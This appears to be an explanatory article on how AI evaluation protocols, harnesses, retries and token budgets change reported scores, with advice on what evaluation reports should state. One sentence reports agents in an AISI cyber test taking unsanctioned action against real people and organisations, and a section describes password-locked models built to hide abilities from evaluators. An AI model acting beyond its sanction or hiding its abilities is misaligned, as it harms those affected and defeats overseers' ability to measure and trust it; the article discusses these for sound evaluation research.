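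Sun credits the gain to the combination of showing the model its first answer and retrying only when it was uncertain. But retrying every question scored slightly higher than retrying selectively, which is evidence against selective retrying as a cause. The study did not test whether showing the first answer helped. Sun acknowledges this, noting that the earlier answer may anchor the model and that a fuller study would remove the answer and the remark about uncertainty separately.

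### The runs that would settle it

As of early December 2026, no published reply, independent rerun or revision that changes these figures is known. Four checks would answer most of the open questions:

| Check | Result that would support Sun | Result that would count against Sun |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step attempt at every question, with an ordinary prompt and the same script | Accuracy stays near 61% | Accuracy reaches about 84% |
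| A more careful reading of the saved first responses | The first score hardly changes | Law and history rise sharply |
| A retry without the earlier answer or the remark about uncertainty | Accuracy falls well below 84% | Accuracy stays at about 84% |
| The trigger recomputed from the original token probabilities | It beats random retries within each subject | It does no better than random retries within each subject |

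The second and fourth checks need no new model calls if the original responses and probabilities still exist. A hundred law responses would be enough to start. If nearly nine in ten are unreadable, as the estimate above requires, anyone reading them will notice within minutes.

The first check is the most informative and takes 12,032 calls, fewer than the triggered retry used. It should use the published weights, because DeepSeek has since moved to its V4 models and the API name in Sun's settings, "deepseek-chat", doesn't specify a version. If that single attempt scores about 84%, the tester should run it as the first attempt in a new triggered retry. Judging by the Qwen results, the gain would probably be about one point.

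## Which protocol to use when judging what a model can do

Whether to quote Sun's 60.72% or LG AI Research's 84.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 depends on how the reader will use the number. A company choosing a product wants to know how well the model handles an ordinary request. A researcher ranking models wants them all tested under the same conditions. A safety evaluator wants to know what a determined user could get from the model, so underestimating its ability is the more serious mistake.

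### One ordinary attempt

Someone using a model at work usually asks once, has no answer key and acts on the reply. The relevant score is the average accuracy of a single attempt, measured through the product and at the settings they will pay for. Pass@k doesn't help, because they would still have to pick out the right attempt. Even a single-attempt score can be slightly too high if it was measured through an API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that chatbots scored 3.4 points lower than APIs on average.

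In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argues for testing models the way people use them. It advises anyone comparing models to rely on tests that use the same settings as OpenAI's products. OpenAI benefits from this advice because those settings raise its scores, but the advice is still good for a buyer.

Reasoning effort matters too, because it affects the price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first only when the model runs at maximum effort. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62 points. In most of OpenAI's launch graphs, which OpenAI chose, the two companies' best scores are similar, but OpenAI's models reach any given score much more cheaply. A lead that exists only at maximum effort is irrelevant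 to a buyer who won't pay for that setting.

For long tasks, the security company Irregular proposes a different measure in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study from March 2026:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

The average number of tokens used per success is high when the token limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, a success would take an average of 2/0.05 = 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 50/0.30 = 167 million at the higher one. A buyer who has many such tasks, can check the results and doesn't need every task done would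 do better with the lower limit.

### Equal conditions

If each model is tested with its own setup, the difference between two scores partly reflects the skill of the engineers who built the setups. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, therefore uses the same setup for every model in ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, and the score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI published higher scores from its own setup, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

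OpenAI objected that the standard setup discarded information its model needed. After every move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old material, a method it calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

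In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the newer GPT-6 Astra both ways on a separate, semi-private set of games. Its adapted setup keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, while the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
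| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort appears to help Astra much more in the standard setup, where scores range over 45 points across effort settings, than in the adapted one, where they range over about three. Maximum effort cost the least in both setups, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the small differences in the adapted scores may be due to chance.

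By November the choice of setup decided which model came first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores below, and the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Standard setup | Score in *Results* | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

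*Results* doesn't name the setup behind each score. Faisal confirms that the GPT and Gemini scores come from adapted setups, and Claude's presumably does too, since it is so far above its standard score. (An earlier post by Mowshowitz gives Claude 79% on the standard setup, which would still put it first.)

Under equal conditions, Claude leads by 11 points. With adapted setups, GPT-6.2 Astra leads, but all three models are within three points of a perfect score, so the test can hardly separate them. Equal conditions aren't neutral, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a setup that deletes it may hurt them more than models trained differently. ARC Prize now treats the two setups as measuring different things and plans to publish labeled results for both.

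Researchers should compare models only within the same setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with the standard setup, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different one. Comparing those scores suggests a 92-point improvement, but the improvement was 55 points when both models used the standard setup.

### What a determined user could obtain

The harness, meaning the software around the model, can't be the whole explanation for Astra's 99.9%, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits it for the score. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction got GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games. But a more elaborate harness got that model to 95.35% on the same games with unchanged weights, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* in July 2026, the month of the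 model's release. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

Some of that score comes from selection. Using scores the model never sees, Zeng and colleagues picked out every game below 80, reran it with more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. The 99% in their title also combines two Claude models, so it isn't a fixed model's score. Even after a generous discount for selection, the score with the same weights rose from 13.3% to somewhere near 95% within weeks. If the tasks had been break-ins instead of games, a safety report based on the standard setup would have been badly wrong almost as soon as it appeared.

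Underestimates matter more here because a missed danger usually costs more than a needless precaution. Let p be the probability that a model has some dangerous ability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worth taking when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for p is 5%. One failed greedy attempt is very weak grounds for putting p below 5%. Even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a 14% chance of success per attempt.

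Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can check each attempt, and one of OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra is a pass@k score. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the model scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled programs. If the attempts are independent, the average score for one attempt could be anywhere from 1 − 0.008^(1/4), or 70%, to 99.2%. The lower figure applies if every task is equally hard for the model, and the upper one if the model always solves 99.2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A defender can use the four-attempt figure, but a buyer would want the single-attempt score, which is missing.

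AISI tests models for misuse with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Strong elicitation has its own risks. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in a cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Evaluators can also overcorrect when they try not to underestimate a model. METR (2024), an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote its example protocol for risks from autonomous systems partly to avoid being too conservative. Evaluators can reasonably set aside a spurious failure, such as one caused by a broken tool. But METR warns that wrongly treating failures as spurious leads to an overestimate, and someone determined to find an ability can explain away almost any failure.

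### Success as a curve over budget

Running attempts with a large token budget also gives the success rate at every smaller budget. Suppose ten attempts at a task get 50 million tokens each, and four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens. The success rate is 10% at 2 million tokens, 20% at 10 million, 30% at 20 million and 40% at 50 million. A tester who had stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported 20% and missed the two later successes.

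AISI and Irregular drew such curves for cyber tasks in March 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields in July:

| Tasks | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 10 million to 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved for the first time |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance up about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 million to 5 million tokens | Performance up about 22% |
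| HealthBench, a test on health | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% and 22% are percentage points.

On the cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, the score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next five points would need another 50 million tokens. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

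Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that cyber and software tasks that take a person ten times as long need about five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A small token budget can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the length doubled every 4.7 months. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the length still doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget that year, it doubled about every three months with the larger one.

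A tester can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or split them into 25 attempts of 2 million. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a short attempt, at least one of the 25 will succeed 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But if it always solves 5% of the tasks and never the rest, 25 attempts still solve only 5%. Repeating short attempts also doesn't help with tasks that need more than 2 million tokens, so a safety evaluator should try both ways of using the tokens.

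More tokens don't always help, and they didn't on *HealthBench*. AISI suspects that gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in code. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mixed set of tasks and found that performance plateaued in longer runs, and that it was hard to choose the right answer from parallel attempts. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the success rate on one set of browsing tasks fell from 83.3% to 80.6% when agents generated eight times as many candidate plans and actions.

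*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other models. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped the agents refine their original strategy but not find a better one.

These results are a reason to measure success at several token budgets instead of only the largest. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it levelled off well before then, more tokens under the same protocol probably wouldn't have changed the score much. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", the point beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

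### When a search finds nothing

A score that levels off under one protocol may still rise under another. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from medium to high added 16.2 points, and the last two steps added 4.5 and 3.4. Changing the setup added another 37 points, although a tester who saw only the shrinking gains could easily have concluded that the model was approaching its limit in the low sixties.

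The password experiments in *The Elicitation Game* tested whether a search can miss an ability the model is known to have. Some models had learned to give poor answers without the password. For others, the researchers used circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it would otherwise use the hidden ability. They then tried to recover the ability without the password through better prompts, steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning.

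On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model, so a tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

The researchers built these models to resist elicitation, so the results don't show how often prompting fails on ordinary models. But they show that a failed search doesn't prove inability, even when the searchers know what they are looking for. A report should list a fine-tuned model's score separately. A safety evaluator needs to include that score for a model with public weights, because anyone can download and fine-tune them.

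### What a report should state

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and observes that only some do so consistently. Much of what a reader needs fits in a single line, such as "GPT-6 Astra, high effort, semi-private games, adapted setup, 99.9%, $18,817". A full report should include:

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, date and interface | A company can change the model behind a name, and its chatbot may score differently from its API |
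| Full prompt, worked examples and tools | A poor prompt can hide much of what a model can do |
| What the model keeps between steps | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes and 99.9% with its reasoning kept |
| Decoding settings and reasoning effort | Claude Fable 5.2's lead disappears one setting below the maximum |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and how many runs hit them | Running out of tokens is different from being unable to do the task |
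| Attempts per question and the rule for combining them | 99.2% within four attempts may mean 70% in one |
| Whether selection used the answer key or the score | Ordinary users have neither |
| How the script read answers, and how many it couldn't read | An unreadable right answer otherwise counts as a lack of ability |
| Which questions the testers used to tune the protocol | Tuning on the test questions makes luck look like ability |
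| Number of questions and spread between runs | On a 30-problem test, one answer is worth 3.3 points |
| Scores from control runs | The gain may come from the instructions instead of the second attempt |
| Cost per attempt and per success | A buyer may get more from a cheaper setting with a lower score |
| Safety filters, and elicitation methods that failed | "No ability found" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers looked |
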